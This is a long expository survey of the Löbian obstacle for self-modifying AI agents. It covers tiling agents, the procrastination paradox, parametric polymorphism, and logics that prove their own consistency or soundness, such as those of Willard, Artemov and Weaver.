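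In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T₀ is the set theory ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ adds uniform reflection for Tₙ. An agent that starts with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times. Its designers have to believe that T₇ is consistent, which follows if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

Starting with a stronger theory does not remove the limit on rewrites. An agent that uses PA_ω, the union of all the theories PAₙ, can approve a successor that uses any PAₙ, so its designers need not fix the number of rewrites in advance. But once the agent has chosen n, only n rewrites remain. Starting from a larger ordinal does not help either, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, even though it was supposed to be more capable.

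### Descending without a last theory

Could the theories get weaker for ever? Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a family of theories that it calls a waterfall, in which

Tₙ is PA with the axioms □φ → φ for every φ, where □ means provability in Tₙ₊₁.

The definition is circular because each theory refers to the next and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* presents a result by Will Sawin, with contributions from Benja Fallenstein, that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies such a definition.

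In this plain form, the theories are inconsistent. PA can prove that each of them proves the consistency of the next, and by a theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, no sequence of consistent theories has this property. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give a consistent version. As in Visser's sequence, PA can't prove for all n at once that each theory proves the consistency of the next, and the proof that the theories are consistent assumes that ZFC is consistent.

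An agent with one of these consistent theories can approve its successor, which can approve the next, and so on without end. But the theories are unsound, so the approvals may be worthless. According to Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox*, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that this unsoundness is unavoidable. If each theory in an infinite series extending PA proves the next one sound, then all the theories have only nonstandard models.

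### The procrastination paradox

That theorem is named after a story about a button. An agent's only goal is that the button gets pressed at some point. At each moment the agent can press it, or do nothing and choose again a moment later. The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. It concludes that the button gets pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

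The story becomes a proof of the theorem once each version has its own theory. Take a computable sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory extends PA and proves the soundness of the next. Let agent n press the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it. (The diagonal lemma supplies sentences with this property.) Now reason in Tₙ:

1. Either agent n + 1 presses the button, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 does.
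2. In the second case, some agent after n + 1 does press it, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.
3. In both cases, some agent after n presses the button.

So Tₙ proves that a later agent presses the button, and agent n does not press it. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses the button, and every theory in the sequence has proved a falsehood.

The theories may still be consistent. For each particular n, PA can verify by calculation that Tₙ has the proof described above, and therefore that agent n doesn't press the button. Each theory therefore proves that some agent presses the button, but also proves of each particular agent that it doesn't. This makes the theories ω-inconsistent, like PA + ¬Con(PA). In a model of such a theory, the agent that presses the button is numbered by a nonstandard element, which is larger than every ordinary natural number.

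The false sentence is Σ2 because it has the form "there is an agent for whose action no proof of a certain kind exists". Step 2 therefore needs only soundness for Σ2 sentences, also called 2-consistency. This agrees with the theorem Łełyk and Walsh start from, which rules out such sequences of 2-consistent theories, so constructing the waterfall more cleverly would not help.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a similar case, in which a mathematician claims to have proved a theorem. Her proof relies on the fact that her advisor proved it, the advisor's proof relies on the advisor's own advisor, and so on without end. PA does not allow this, because in PA one can infer a sentence from the fact that someone else proved it only if that proof was in a weaker system. Each advisor would have to use a weaker system than the student, so the sequence would have to end at someone who proved the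 theorem without relying on an advisor's proof.

Fallenstein and Soares therefore see an advantage in the obstacle. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. A remedy has to let agents trust their successors without letting them put off the task forever.

### Sound theories for limited goals

A sequence that asserts less can avoid the paradox. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes work with Paul Christiano that replaces soundness with consistency. Let ψ(n) mean "n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction", and let

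Tₙ = PA + (ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)).

For any particular n, PA can check ψ(n) by calculation, so if ZFC is consistent, each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The argument that all these theories are in fact consistent is much the same as the one for Visser's sequence. Their soundness then follows, because each theory has only one axiom beyond PA, and that axiom is true if the next theory is consistent. No such argument works for the waterfall, because its axioms assert that the next theory's theorems are true, which consistency does not guarantee.

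Consistency is enough for line 3 if the goal is a Π1 sentence (a claim that every number passes some check), because a consistent theory containing PA proves no false Π1 sentences. PA can prove this, so Tₙ proves that every Π1 sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. If a finite calculation can determine whether the successor performs c, then c → G is also Π1. Goals such as "do not destroy the world" are Π1 if a computation can determine whether the world still exists at a given time.

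These theories do not conflict with the results on descending sequences, because PA cannot prove that the whole sequence descends, and consistency is far weaker than 2-consistency. The agents do lose the ability to trust one another about goals that require something to happen *eventually*. For example, agent n may learn that Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent presses the button, but it cannot conclude from this that a later agent does. Some agent will still press the button, because agent n holds back only if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it, and Tₙ proves only truths.

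The theories still get weaker, since Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁) and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But a common measure of a theory's strength, its proof-theoretic ordinal, is constant from some point on, because it never increases along the sequence and ordinals cannot decrease forever. An agent that starts with a theory beyond that point can have arbitrarily many successors of similar mathematical strength. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the sequence has the same ordinal as PA, but did not have time to check.

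Fallenstein and Soares show that such sequences can also handle goals that involve doing well, if the future is discounted. Suppose the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each time t, multiplied by a weight γₜ, and the weights have a finite sum. The agent needs a proof that the total for an action a is at least the total for the fallback. Written directly, that compares two infinite sums. But it is equivalent to the claim that for all times s and s′,

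(the total for a up to time s) + (all the weight after s) ≥ (the total for the fallback up to time s′).

The second term on the left is what a would add to the sum if it earned the maximum utility at every moment after s. This term approaches zero as s increases, so the inequality for all s and s′ is equivalent to the comparison of the infinite sums. If the weights, their sum and the utilities are computable rational numbers, a calculation can check each case. The whole claim is then Π1, so a parent can trust a successor's proof of it.

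### Parametric polymorphism

The remaining remedy in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper lets parent and successor use exactly the same theory. Fallenstein devised it, under the name parametric polymorphism. The agents' language gains a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the theory does not specify. In one formulation, the theory K consists of PA and, for every formula φ(κ), the axiom

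κ > 0 → (□_K φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

If K proves something about κ, then it is true of κ − 1. Reflection thus costs one unit of κ each time.

K is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because they begin with the condition κ > 0. Suppose all of K's axioms are true when κ is k. Then its theorems are also true when κ is k, so if K proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true. This is what the new axioms require when κ is k + 1. By induction, K's axioms are true for every value of κ.

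Löb's theorem still holds for K. The axiom for ⊥ amounts to κ > 0 → Con(K), but K cannot prove κ > 0, because κ might be 0, so K does not prove its own consistency.

To use K, the agents need a goal that one can divide by time. Let G(t) mean that nothing has gone wrong up to time t. The agent at time n performs an action b only if K proves b → G(n + κ). It can approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule as follows:

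1. The successor, at time n + 1, performs c only if K proves c → G(n + 1 + κ).
2. If κ > 0, the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, which gives c → G(n + κ).
3. If κ = 0, then G(n + κ) is just G(n). It means that nothing has gone wrong so far, which the parent can check.

In both cases the successor's action leads to G(n + κ), which is what the parent had to prove. The parent loses one unit of κ by relying on the successor's proof, but that proof reaches one step further into the future than the parent's, which makes up for the loss.

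For any particular value of κ, this is a finite descent like the one from PA₂ to PA. If κ is 5 for the first agent, the next corresponds to 4, and so on. But the theory does not specify where the descent ends, and the agents never discover anything about κ, so they can always build a successor of the same strength. A reply made this point to a reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* who had supposed that some agent in the chain would eventually discover that κ was too small and fail to build such a successor.

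Someone who knows that K is sound for every value of κ can conclude that G(n + k) is true for every k, so nothing ever goes wrong. The agents cannot draw this conclusion. When a successor proves a sentence φ that does not mention κ, its parent can infer only κ > 0 → φ. If the successor has only that weakened form, the parent gets κ > 1 → φ, so trust in fixed facts weakens along the chain. The same loss prevents procrastination, because an agent that considers leaving the button to its successor can prove only that the button gets pressed if κ > 0, and so has to press it itself.

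### Does the paradox matter in a finite world?

In the comments on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader objects that the paradox is an induction without a base case. The agents show that each can pass the task on, but not that the passing on ever ends. If the universe is finite, or the first agent builds in a deadline, the chain ends and the last agent presses the button. Another reader finds it hard to take the problem seriously, because many ways of reasoning break down in infinite decision problems and such problems seem unlikely to arise.

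The reply in that discussion is that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that the way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal theory of reasoning that misses this leaves out some part of how people reason, and we would want to know what that part is before relying on the theory.

Discounting is another answer, since it makes pressing the button later worth less. But with a continuous utility function, events far enough in the future make almost no difference, so a flourishing civilisation that lasts a very long time and then dies out is worth almost as much as one that never ends. The discussion leaves open whether anyone should accept this consequence.

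The post shows that the paradox does not depend on formal proofs. It uses a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will. If this probability were below 1 for one agent, it would also be below 1 for the next. The next agent would then have to press, which would make the first agent's probability 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore always answer that a later agent will press the button. But then no agent has to press it, and the oracle's answers remain consistent if none does.

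### Soundness as a relation to the world

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects to the model's treatment of soundness as something to prove inside a formal system. A formal system by itself only manipulates symbols. Its theorems are true or false under a semantic map, which lies outside the system and connects its sentences with the world. On this view, whether a successor is trustworthy depends on how well its sentences match the world, and the agent should not try to settle that by a proof in its own logic.

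PA's soundness is a relation between PA and the standard model N, and by Tarski's theorem PA cannot express it. People who trust PA do so because they have N in mind, not because of anything PA proves. It is less clear how this helps Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. The agent acts only on theorems of a theory T, so a judgement about how T relates to its intended model can affect the agent's actions only through what T proves.

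If T gains axioms stating that its own theorems about actions are true under the map, line 3 of the derivation follows, and Löb's theorem applies however the map is defined. For example, Berarducci and Mamino's box is defined purely semantically, but PA still proves reflection for a sentence under that box only if it proves the sentence itself. If the judgement stays outside T, the agent needs an additional rule for when to act without a proof that its action achieves G. Such an agent may well be better than the one in the model, but the rule must be stated before anyone can check whether it would also let the agent postpone pressing the button for ever.

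Nik Weaver's reply to the paper keeps the question inside logic and drops a premise of Löb's theorem instead.

### A level that never changes

A more practical suggestion is to let the agent rewrite every part of itself except a proof checker. The designers, who believe that PA is sound, prove once that nothing harmful passes the checker, so no version of the agent has to prove that the checker is reliable.

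Self-rewriting works if the agent may make any change that leaves its proof checker in place, but not if the checker demands a PA proof that each rewrite achieves the goal. Such a proof would have to show that whatever the rewritten agent later gets past the checker is good. That requires reflection for PA, which PA cannot prove. In the version that works, the designers prove soundness in a theory stronger than PA, and the agent follows a rule whose justification it cannot reproduce.

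A rule that refers to one unchangeable component ties the agent to a fixed architecture. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a self-improving system may want to change its design radically, for instance by spreading itself over many computers so that no single part plays the role of the original agent. The agent cannot use the rule to evaluate such a change, or to evaluate the construction of a separate agent with a different proof system.

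A comment on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggests having agents trust their predecessors instead of their successors. If the first thesis advisor accepts only what some formal system proves, and each later mathematician takes the predecessor's word as an axiom, no obstacle arises. The commenter suspects that the demand to trust one's successors over an unlimited number of generations is a flaw in MIRI's framework, not a fundamental problem. The direction does matter, because a chain of successors, unlike a chain of predecessors, need not end. But an agent must decide whether to build a successor before that successor has proved anything, so trusting predecessors does not tell it whether to build one.

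### Agents that do not act on proofs

No one expects a realistic agent to deduce each of its actions from axioms. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a machine-learning researcher doubts that self-modification deserves separate treatment, arguing that nearly every form of learning is self-modification and that existing algorithms constantly modify themselves without proving anything. Other critics add that engineers routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though no algorithm can decide such facts for programs in general.

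That last point does not address the obstacle, which arises even for an exact copy of the agent and does not depend on unusual programs that are safe but cannot be proved safe. An engineer who verifies a program usually works in a theory at least as strong as anything the program relies on, as A₁ does with A₀.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but give two reasons for studying the model anyway. Logic suits reasoning about source code, and they think a self-improving system would probably use it where it needs very high confidence in a property of its next version. An agent that modifies itself a very large number of times needs such confidence each time, because small chances of error add up. Few learning algorithms need this confidence now, because their designers do not rely on them to preserve a property through an unlimited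 series of redesigns.

Their second reason is that much of the analysis probably carries over to agents that do not use proofs, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But a system that Christiano and colleagues designed partly to get around the obstacle, by replacing proofs with probabilities, allows the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

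## Systems that prove their own consistency or soundness by dropping a premise

Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem depend on three premises: the theory contains enough arithmetic, its provability formula satisfies the three derivability conditions, and the sentences at issue are Con(PA) and the instances of □φ → φ. By dropping these premises one at a time, logicians have obtained systems that prove something resembling their own consistency or soundness.

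### Rosser's predicate and the derivability conditions

Let Rφ stand for provability in Rosser's sense: some number y codes a proof of φ, and no number up to y codes a proof of ¬φ. PA proves ¬R⊥ as follows:

1. PA proves ¬⊥, so some particular number k codes a proof of ¬⊥.
2. No number y from k upwards can make R⊥ true, because k codes a proof of ¬⊥ and is no larger than y.
3. Only the numbers below k remain. None of them codes a proof of ⊥, and PA can verify this by checking them one at a time.

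The argument covers only proofs with codes up to k, so ¬R⊥ is little evidence of consistency. In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), an exchange on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Heck points out that even Robinson arithmetic proves the corresponding statement for many *inconsistent* theories. It is enough that the first proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes before the first proof of 0 = 1.

R satisfies condition 1, so by Löb's argument it cannot satisfy both condition 2 (distribution over implication) and condition 3 (Rφ → RRφ). Condition 2 may fail because the proof of ψ built from proofs of φ → ψ and φ may have a larger code than some proof of ¬ψ. This never happens if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that it never happens.

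The order in which the codes list the proofs determines whether condition 2, condition 3, or both fail. Kurahashi's *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) surveys the constructions. Bernardi and Montagna, and independently Arai, found an ordering for which condition 2 holds, so condition 3 fails. Arai also found one for which condition 3 holds and condition 2 fails, and Guaspari and Solovay found orderings for which both fail.

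Andrzej Mostowski's predicate Mφ is even simpler. It means "some number codes a proof of φ and does not code a proof of ⊥". PA proves ¬M⊥ trivially, because M⊥ contradicts itself. Mostowski's predicate satisfies conditions 1 and 3 but not condition 2. If PA had proofs of both φ and φ → ⊥, then Mφ and M(φ → ⊥) would be true, but M⊥ would still be false.

With predicates like these, "no contradiction is provable" can mean either that ⊥ has no proof or that no sentence has both a proof and a refutation. PA proves the two equivalent for the ordinary box, but in general the second is stronger. Hilbert and Bernays's 1939 conditions guarantee only that the second is unprovable. Kurahashi constructs Rosser predicates that satisfy these conditions, although PA proves that ⊥ is unprovable in Rosser's sense.

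### Arithmetic in which products need not exist

The logician Dan Willard kept a natural definition of proof and weakened the arithmetic instead. His "self-justifying" systems have an axiom stating that no contradiction can be proved from the system's axioms, including this axiom itself. Adding such an axiom to PA makes it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem, so Willard had to show that some weaker theories remain consistent when one is added.

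*How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) discusses systems in which multiplication is a relation among three numbers, "x times y is z", rather than a function that always has a value. Such a system can prove statements about the products that exist, but it does not prove that every two numbers have a product.

This greatly affects how large a number a short proof can reach. Doubling a number adds one binary digit, while squaring it roughly doubles the number of digits. Starting from 2, a hundred doublings give a number with about a hundred binary digits, and a hundred squarings give one with about 2¹⁰⁰ digits. Reasoning about proofs inside a theory requires numbers large enough to code those proofs, and a theory without total multiplication may not prove that such numbers exist.

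The consistency axiom also concerns a specific method of proof, the semantic tableau. To prove φ by this method, one assumes ¬φ and breaks it into simpler parts until every branch of the analysis contains a contradiction. Because the method has no modus ponens rule, the usual argument for condition 2, which joins two proofs and adds a last line, does not work. A tableau proof of ψ does exist whenever φ → ψ and φ have tableau proofs, but it may be far longer than the two combined, and a weak theory may be unable to prove that it exists.

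These exceptions depend on both the system's arithmetic assumptions and its logic. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports Willard's proof that two of his tableau systems stop being exceptions if one adds the assumption that multiplication is total. Every instance of φ ∨ ¬φ already has a tableau proof, but making these instances axioms lets a tableau branch on φ ∨ ¬φ at any point, which has the effect of modus ponens. The sentence "I am consistent" then refers to a more powerful notion of proof, and Willard says its meaning has fundamentally changed.

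Willard concedes that such weak structures have significant disadvantages. Their proof of consistency is also one line long, because consistency is an axiom. The reason to believe that this axiom does not make the system inconsistent is Willard's proof in a stronger theory.

### Consistency as a series of statements

Sergei Artemov leaves PA and its proof predicate unchanged but drops the assumption that consistency must be a single sentence. Let C(n) be "n does not code a proof of ⊥", so that Con(PA) is the sentence ∀x C(x). Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs, treated consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., with one statement for each possible derivation.

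PA proves every statement in this series, by calculation, but that alone does not amount to a proof of the series within PA. Artemov therefore requires a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

- the selector, a function s that computes from each n a PA proof of the nth statement;
- the verifier, a single PA proof that s(x) codes a proof of the xth statement, for every x.

The selector must be primitive recursive, which means that a program can compute it with loops whose length it fixes before they start.

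Mathematicians already reason this way. Complete induction lets one assume that a property holds for all smaller numbers when proving it for a given number. No single sentence of PA states this principle for all formulas ψ(x), so textbooks give a recipe for proving each instance by applying ordinary induction to "ψ holds for all numbers below x". This recipe is a selector, and PA can verify that it always works. Artemov argues that if such proofs do not count, then PA does not prove complete induction either.

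The selector for PA's consistency uses a truth predicate for each level of formula complexity. Given a derivation D, it computes a bound n on the complexity of the formulas in D and produces a PA proof that every line of D satisfies the level-n truth predicate. Since 0 = 1 does not satisfy that predicate, it does not occur in D. PA proves that this procedure succeeds for every D, although different derivations need different predicates.

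Moshe Vardi suggested an example that shows the idea without truth predicates. The theory W is the union of the theories obtained by starting with PA and repeatedly adding the consistency statement of the theory reached so far. Any derivation in W uses only the axioms of some finite stage, and the consistency of that stage is an axiom of W, so the derivation does not end in a contradiction. Vardi asked in 2021 what was wrong with this as a proof of W's consistency using W itself. Artemov answers that it is a valid selector proof, although W does not prove the sentence Con(W).

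### Is it a proof of consistency?

The obvious objection is that the verifier establishes only that for every x, PA *proves* C(ẋ). To conclude that C(x) holds for every x, one needs uniform reflection for PA, which PA does not prove. PA together with the practice of accepting selector proofs is then a new system, and it is misleading to call its results provable in PA.

Heck's version of the objection is that the weaker claim establishes almost nothing about the theory. For every theory T containing Robinson arithmetic, even PA + 0 = 1, PA with induction restricted to Σ1 formulas proves that T proves each statement "n does not code a T-proof of ⊥". The reasoning is the same as in the earlier example for uniform reflection, and it does not require T to be consistent. Artemov replied that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov himself had rejected. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was just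 an informal version of a proof of that same formula.

Artemov's 2024 paper illustrates the disagreement with a selector that checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector returns the calculation that confirms this. If x does, the selector extends that proof to one of C(x), since anything follows from a contradiction. PA can verify that this selector always works, so it meets the formal definition. Artemov nonetheless denies that it proves consistency, because it would supply a fake proof of C(x) even if x did code a contradiction.

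In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) therefore requires both an ordinary mathematical proof that no derivation ends in a contradiction and a formalization showing that the proof uses no principle beyond PA. Theories such as PA + 0 = 1 have no such ordinary proof. Artemov accepts that someone must judge informally whether a selector reflects a genuine argument, but he points out that the usual account also needs an informal judgement to justify choosing Con(PA) over the Rosser version, which PA proves.

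The comparison is fair up to a point, but Artemov's case depends more on judgement. Preferring Con(PA) to the Rosser version means choosing a formula, and whether PA proves that formula is then a mathematical question. Artemov's two selectors both have verifiers for the same series, and the difference between them is the informal argument behind one, which assumes that PA's axioms are true. Artemov says that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

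He also argues that Con(PA) is too strong, because in a nonstandard model it also covers infinite elements, which do not code actual derivations. He adds that extending PA with all the statements C(n) yields no new theorems, while extending it with Con(PA) does. Both points are correct, but they also hold for any true sentence ∀x G(x) that PA does not prove, if a calculation can check each G(n). In the standard model, the quantifier in Con(PA) ranges over exactly the ordinary numbers.

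Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, argues that PA proves consistency equivalent to the series. To carry out the argument in PA, however, he has to express "every statement in the series holds" as an arithmetical sentence, using the truth predicate for Σ1 formulas. PA then proves that *this* sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). PA therefore proves each statement in the series, and proves that it proves each one, but does not prove that they all hold.

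### How far selector proofs reach

Timothy Chow objected in a message to the same mailing list, *Provability of Consistency* (2019), that if proving each instance were enough, any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, however advanced, would make the conjecture provable by elementary means. For each instance, a calculation can confirm that a particular even number is the sum of two primes. Requiring a verifier meets this objection, because PA must then also prove that the calculation always succeeds.

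The verifier also excludes some true consistency claims. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). To see why, suppose PA proves "for every x, PA proves G(ẋ)", where a calculation can check G. If G failed for some x, PA would also prove ¬G(ẋ) and be inconsistent. Hence PA + Con(PA) proves ∀x G(x). If G(x) is "x does not code a proof of ⊥ in PA + Con(PA)", then PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

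The same argument applied to the series for PA itself shows only that PA + Con(PA) proves Con(PA).

*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that PA has selector proofs of consistency for some theories between PA and PA + Con(PA), namely PA extended by α iterations of slow consistency, for every α below ε₀. Under the original definition of slow consistency, ε₀ iterations reach Con(PA), so the result goes up to the point where Kurahashi and Sinclaire's limit applies. Gadsby remains neutral on whether such proofs establish consistency in Hilbert's sense and treats them as a technical tool.

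A lemma that Artemov credits to Gadsby shows that Gödel's theorem rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency. A selector proof is compact if all the proofs it produces use one fixed finite list of PA's axioms. PA proves uniform reflection for any such list, so it can derive the single sentence ∀x F(x) from a compact selector proof. For consistency, that is the sentence Gödel's theorem shows PA cannot prove. Artemov's selector proof is not compact, because more complex derivations require induction for more complex formulas, with no upper limit on their complexity.

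Harald Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends selector proofs to other theories that prove reflection for their finite fragments, including the set theory ZF. Artemov's 2026 paper concludes more broadly that self-verifying theorem provers and AI systems face no logical barrier. This does not follow for the agents in the previous section. An agent that must rely on its successor's proofs has to get from "c → G has a proof" to c → G before it has seen the proof. A selector proof justifies that step only for a specific proof that the agent can write down and check.

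### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Nik Weaver's system was a direct response to the Löbian obstacle. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that reasons in a theory S and may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. It builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The report establishes □A, meaning that A is provable in S, but it does not establish A, so the machine may not act unless it checks the assistant's proof line by line.

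Letting □A, □□A and so on license the action too would fix this case. But suppose the machine proves A ∨ □A. The action is permitted if A holds and also if □A holds. Yet the machine may not have proved A, □A, or A preceded by any longer string of boxes, so it is still not permitted to act. Weaver calls this the paradox of disjunctive trust and credits the formulation to Cameron Freer.

His solution adds a predicate to the language for being *assertible*, meaning that a perfect rational justification exists. In a mathematical context, that justification is a proof in the informal sense, not a derivation in a fixed formal system. Weaver writes the predicate as a box. To keep it apart from provability, write △A for "A is assertible". Its axioms are:

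1. △(A ∨ B) ↔ (△A ∨ △B)
2. △(A ∧ B) ↔ (△A ∧ △B)
3. ∃n △A(ṅ) → △∃n A(n)
4. △∀n A(n) ↔ ∀n △A(ṅ)
5. △(A → B) → (△A → △B)
6. A → △A, for every formula A, including those that contain △.

Weaver calls axiom 6 *capture*. The corresponding principle for the ordinary box, φ → □φ, is false for Gödel's sentence. Capture is plausible for informal proof if asserting A means claiming to have a proof of A, because anyone with a proof should be able to recognise it as one.

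The system lacks the converse, △A → A, which Weaver calls *release*. Adopting it would mean assuming that every proof is sound, including proofs that use release, and Weaver regards that as circular.

### Why the logic is intuitionistic

For formulas that contain △, the system also lacks the law of excluded middle, A ∨ ¬A, and does not allow inferring A from ¬¬A. Weaver adds excluded middle as an axiom for all purely arithmetical formulas, so every theorem of ordinary arithmetic remains provable.

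Since △ is a predicate of codes, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which the system proves L ↔ ¬△L. Both omissions prevent this liar sentence from producing a contradiction.

1. Suppose L. Then ¬△L holds, but capture gives △L. This is a contradiction, so ¬L.
2. By capture, △¬L.
3. If △L also held, then L and ¬L would both be assertible, so △⊥ would hold. Hence △L → △⊥.

If the system had release, △L would imply L, which line 1 refutes. The system would then prove ¬△L, which is equivalent to L, and would be inconsistent.

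By excluded middle, either △L or ¬△L holds. If △L holds, △⊥ follows by line 3. If ¬△L holds, then so does L, which contradicts line 1, so △⊥ follows again. The system would then prove that a contradiction is assertible. In intuitionistic logic the derivation stops at ¬L, which means ¬¬△L, because the logic doesn't allow the step from ¬¬△L to △L.

### In what sense the system proves its own soundness

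Let S be a theory in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. Weaver extends it to a theory S△ that has the axioms of S, axioms 1–6, and induction and logic for the larger language. He then adds one more sentence, the *jump axiom*, which states that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. S△ proves the following:

1. Every axiom other than the jump axiom is assertible, by the jump axiom.
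2. The jump axiom is assertible too, by capture.
3. If A and A → B are assertible, so is B, by axiom 5. Axiom 4 extends this to steps that involve quantifiers.
4. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of S△ is assertible.

The last line is a single sentence, ∀x(Prov(x) → △(x)), where Prov now means provability in S△ itself. △ takes the place of the truth predicate that PA lacks. Tarski's theorem does not rule it out, because △A and A need not be equivalent.

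S△ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like PA, it proves that, for every number x, it can prove "x does not code a proof of ⊥". It therefore proves that all these sentences are assertible and, by axiom 4, that their generalisation, Con(S△), is assertible too. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because without release S△ cannot infer Con(S△) from △Con(S△).

Weaver proves that if S is arithmetically sound, then for any false arithmetical sentence A, S△ proves none of A, △A, △△A, and so on. So any arithmetical sentence that S△ proves assertible is true. His proof sorts false sentences into levels. False arithmetical sentences count as false from level 0 onwards, and △A counts as false one level after A does. He then checks that no axiom ever counts as false and that the rule of inference never leads to a sentence that does.

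Even if S is consistent, S△ may prove △⊥. For example, if S is PA + ¬Con(PA), then S△ proves that S△ proves ⊥, and by its own soundness theorem it proves △⊥.

### Disjunctive trust resolved

Weaver gives his agents one extra rule: whenever A licenses an action, △A licenses it too. A machine that reasons in S△ and has proved A ∨ □A, with □ for provability in S△, can now continue:

1. A ∨ □A.
2. A ∨ △A, since every theorem is assertible.
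3. △A ∨ △A, by capture.
4. △A, which licenses the action.

The assistant's report is even simpler, because □A implies △A directly. The rule also covers a machine whose permission requires ∀n A(n) and which has proved, for every n, that A(n) is provable. Assertible soundness gives △A(ṅ) for every n, and axiom 4 then gives △∀n A(n).

The rule does not let an agent simply delete boxes. For example, PA proves □Con(PA) → □⊥, the claim that PA is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency. Deleting the boxes would turn this truth into Con(PA) → ⊥, which is false. Weaver's system proves □A → △A but not the reverse, so it cannot replace the box in front of Con(PA), which is in the antecedent, with △.

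### A contradiction may be assertible

These results depend on △, but S△ does little to constrain which sentences △ applies to. Weaver notes that any model of S becomes a model of S△ if △ holds of every sentence. In such a model, "every theorem is assertible" is trivially true because every sentence is assertible. The soundness theorem of S△ is therefore compatible with △⊥.

Adding ¬△⊥ as an axiom would not repair this, because it makes the system inconsistent. For the liar sentence L, line 1 above gives ¬¬△L, and line 3 gives △L → △⊥. Together they give ¬¬△⊥, so S△ already refutes ¬△⊥, the claim that no contradiction is assertible. S△ does not prove △⊥ itself only because it lacks excluded middle.

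Löb's theorem explains the failure more generally. Capture yields conditions 1 and 3 for △, and axiom 5 is condition 2. The proof of Löb's theorem does not use excluded middle, so the theorem applies to △, and S△ proves △φ → φ only when it proves φ. Weaver replaces the demand for □φ → φ with □φ → △φ, but still has no general way to get from △φ to φ.

A designer who believes that S is sound has a good answer, since the theorem about levels guarantees that no false arithmetical sentence will license an action through △. But the designer proves that theorem outside S△, from the soundness of S. The machine acts on a rule whose reliability it cannot establish, as in the proposal of a fixed proof checker. Weaver adds a rule flexible enough to handle disjunctions and generalisations.

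Weaver acknowledges that this does not settle the case of a successor that acts independently, because the parent must then endorse all the successor's future judgements in advance. He suggests either restricting the second agent to proving theorems or using constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i performs an action only if it can prove that the action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over, that is, with κᵢ triangles in front. The parent loses one triangle by relying on its successor's proof, and the difference between the constants offsets this loss. All the agents use the same theory, but κ₁ would have to be larger than every ordinary number, and Weaver describes the solution as nonstandard. Activating another agent also counts as acting, so the criterion alone does not ensure that any agent in the chain ever achieves the goal.

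### Reasoners without introspection

Seth Ahrenbach asks the same question about logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means that an agent knows φ and Bφ that it believes φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four ingredients that together yield Löb's theorem for such an operator. With B as the example, they are:

- *Self-reference*: the language has sentences ψ equivalent to Bψ → φ.
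- *Distribution*: B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ).
- *Necessitation*: if φ is a theorem, so is Bφ.
- *Positive introspection*: Bφ → BBφ.

These are the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions, applied to an agent. Raymond Smullyan had drawn this parallel between reasoners and formal systems in 1986.

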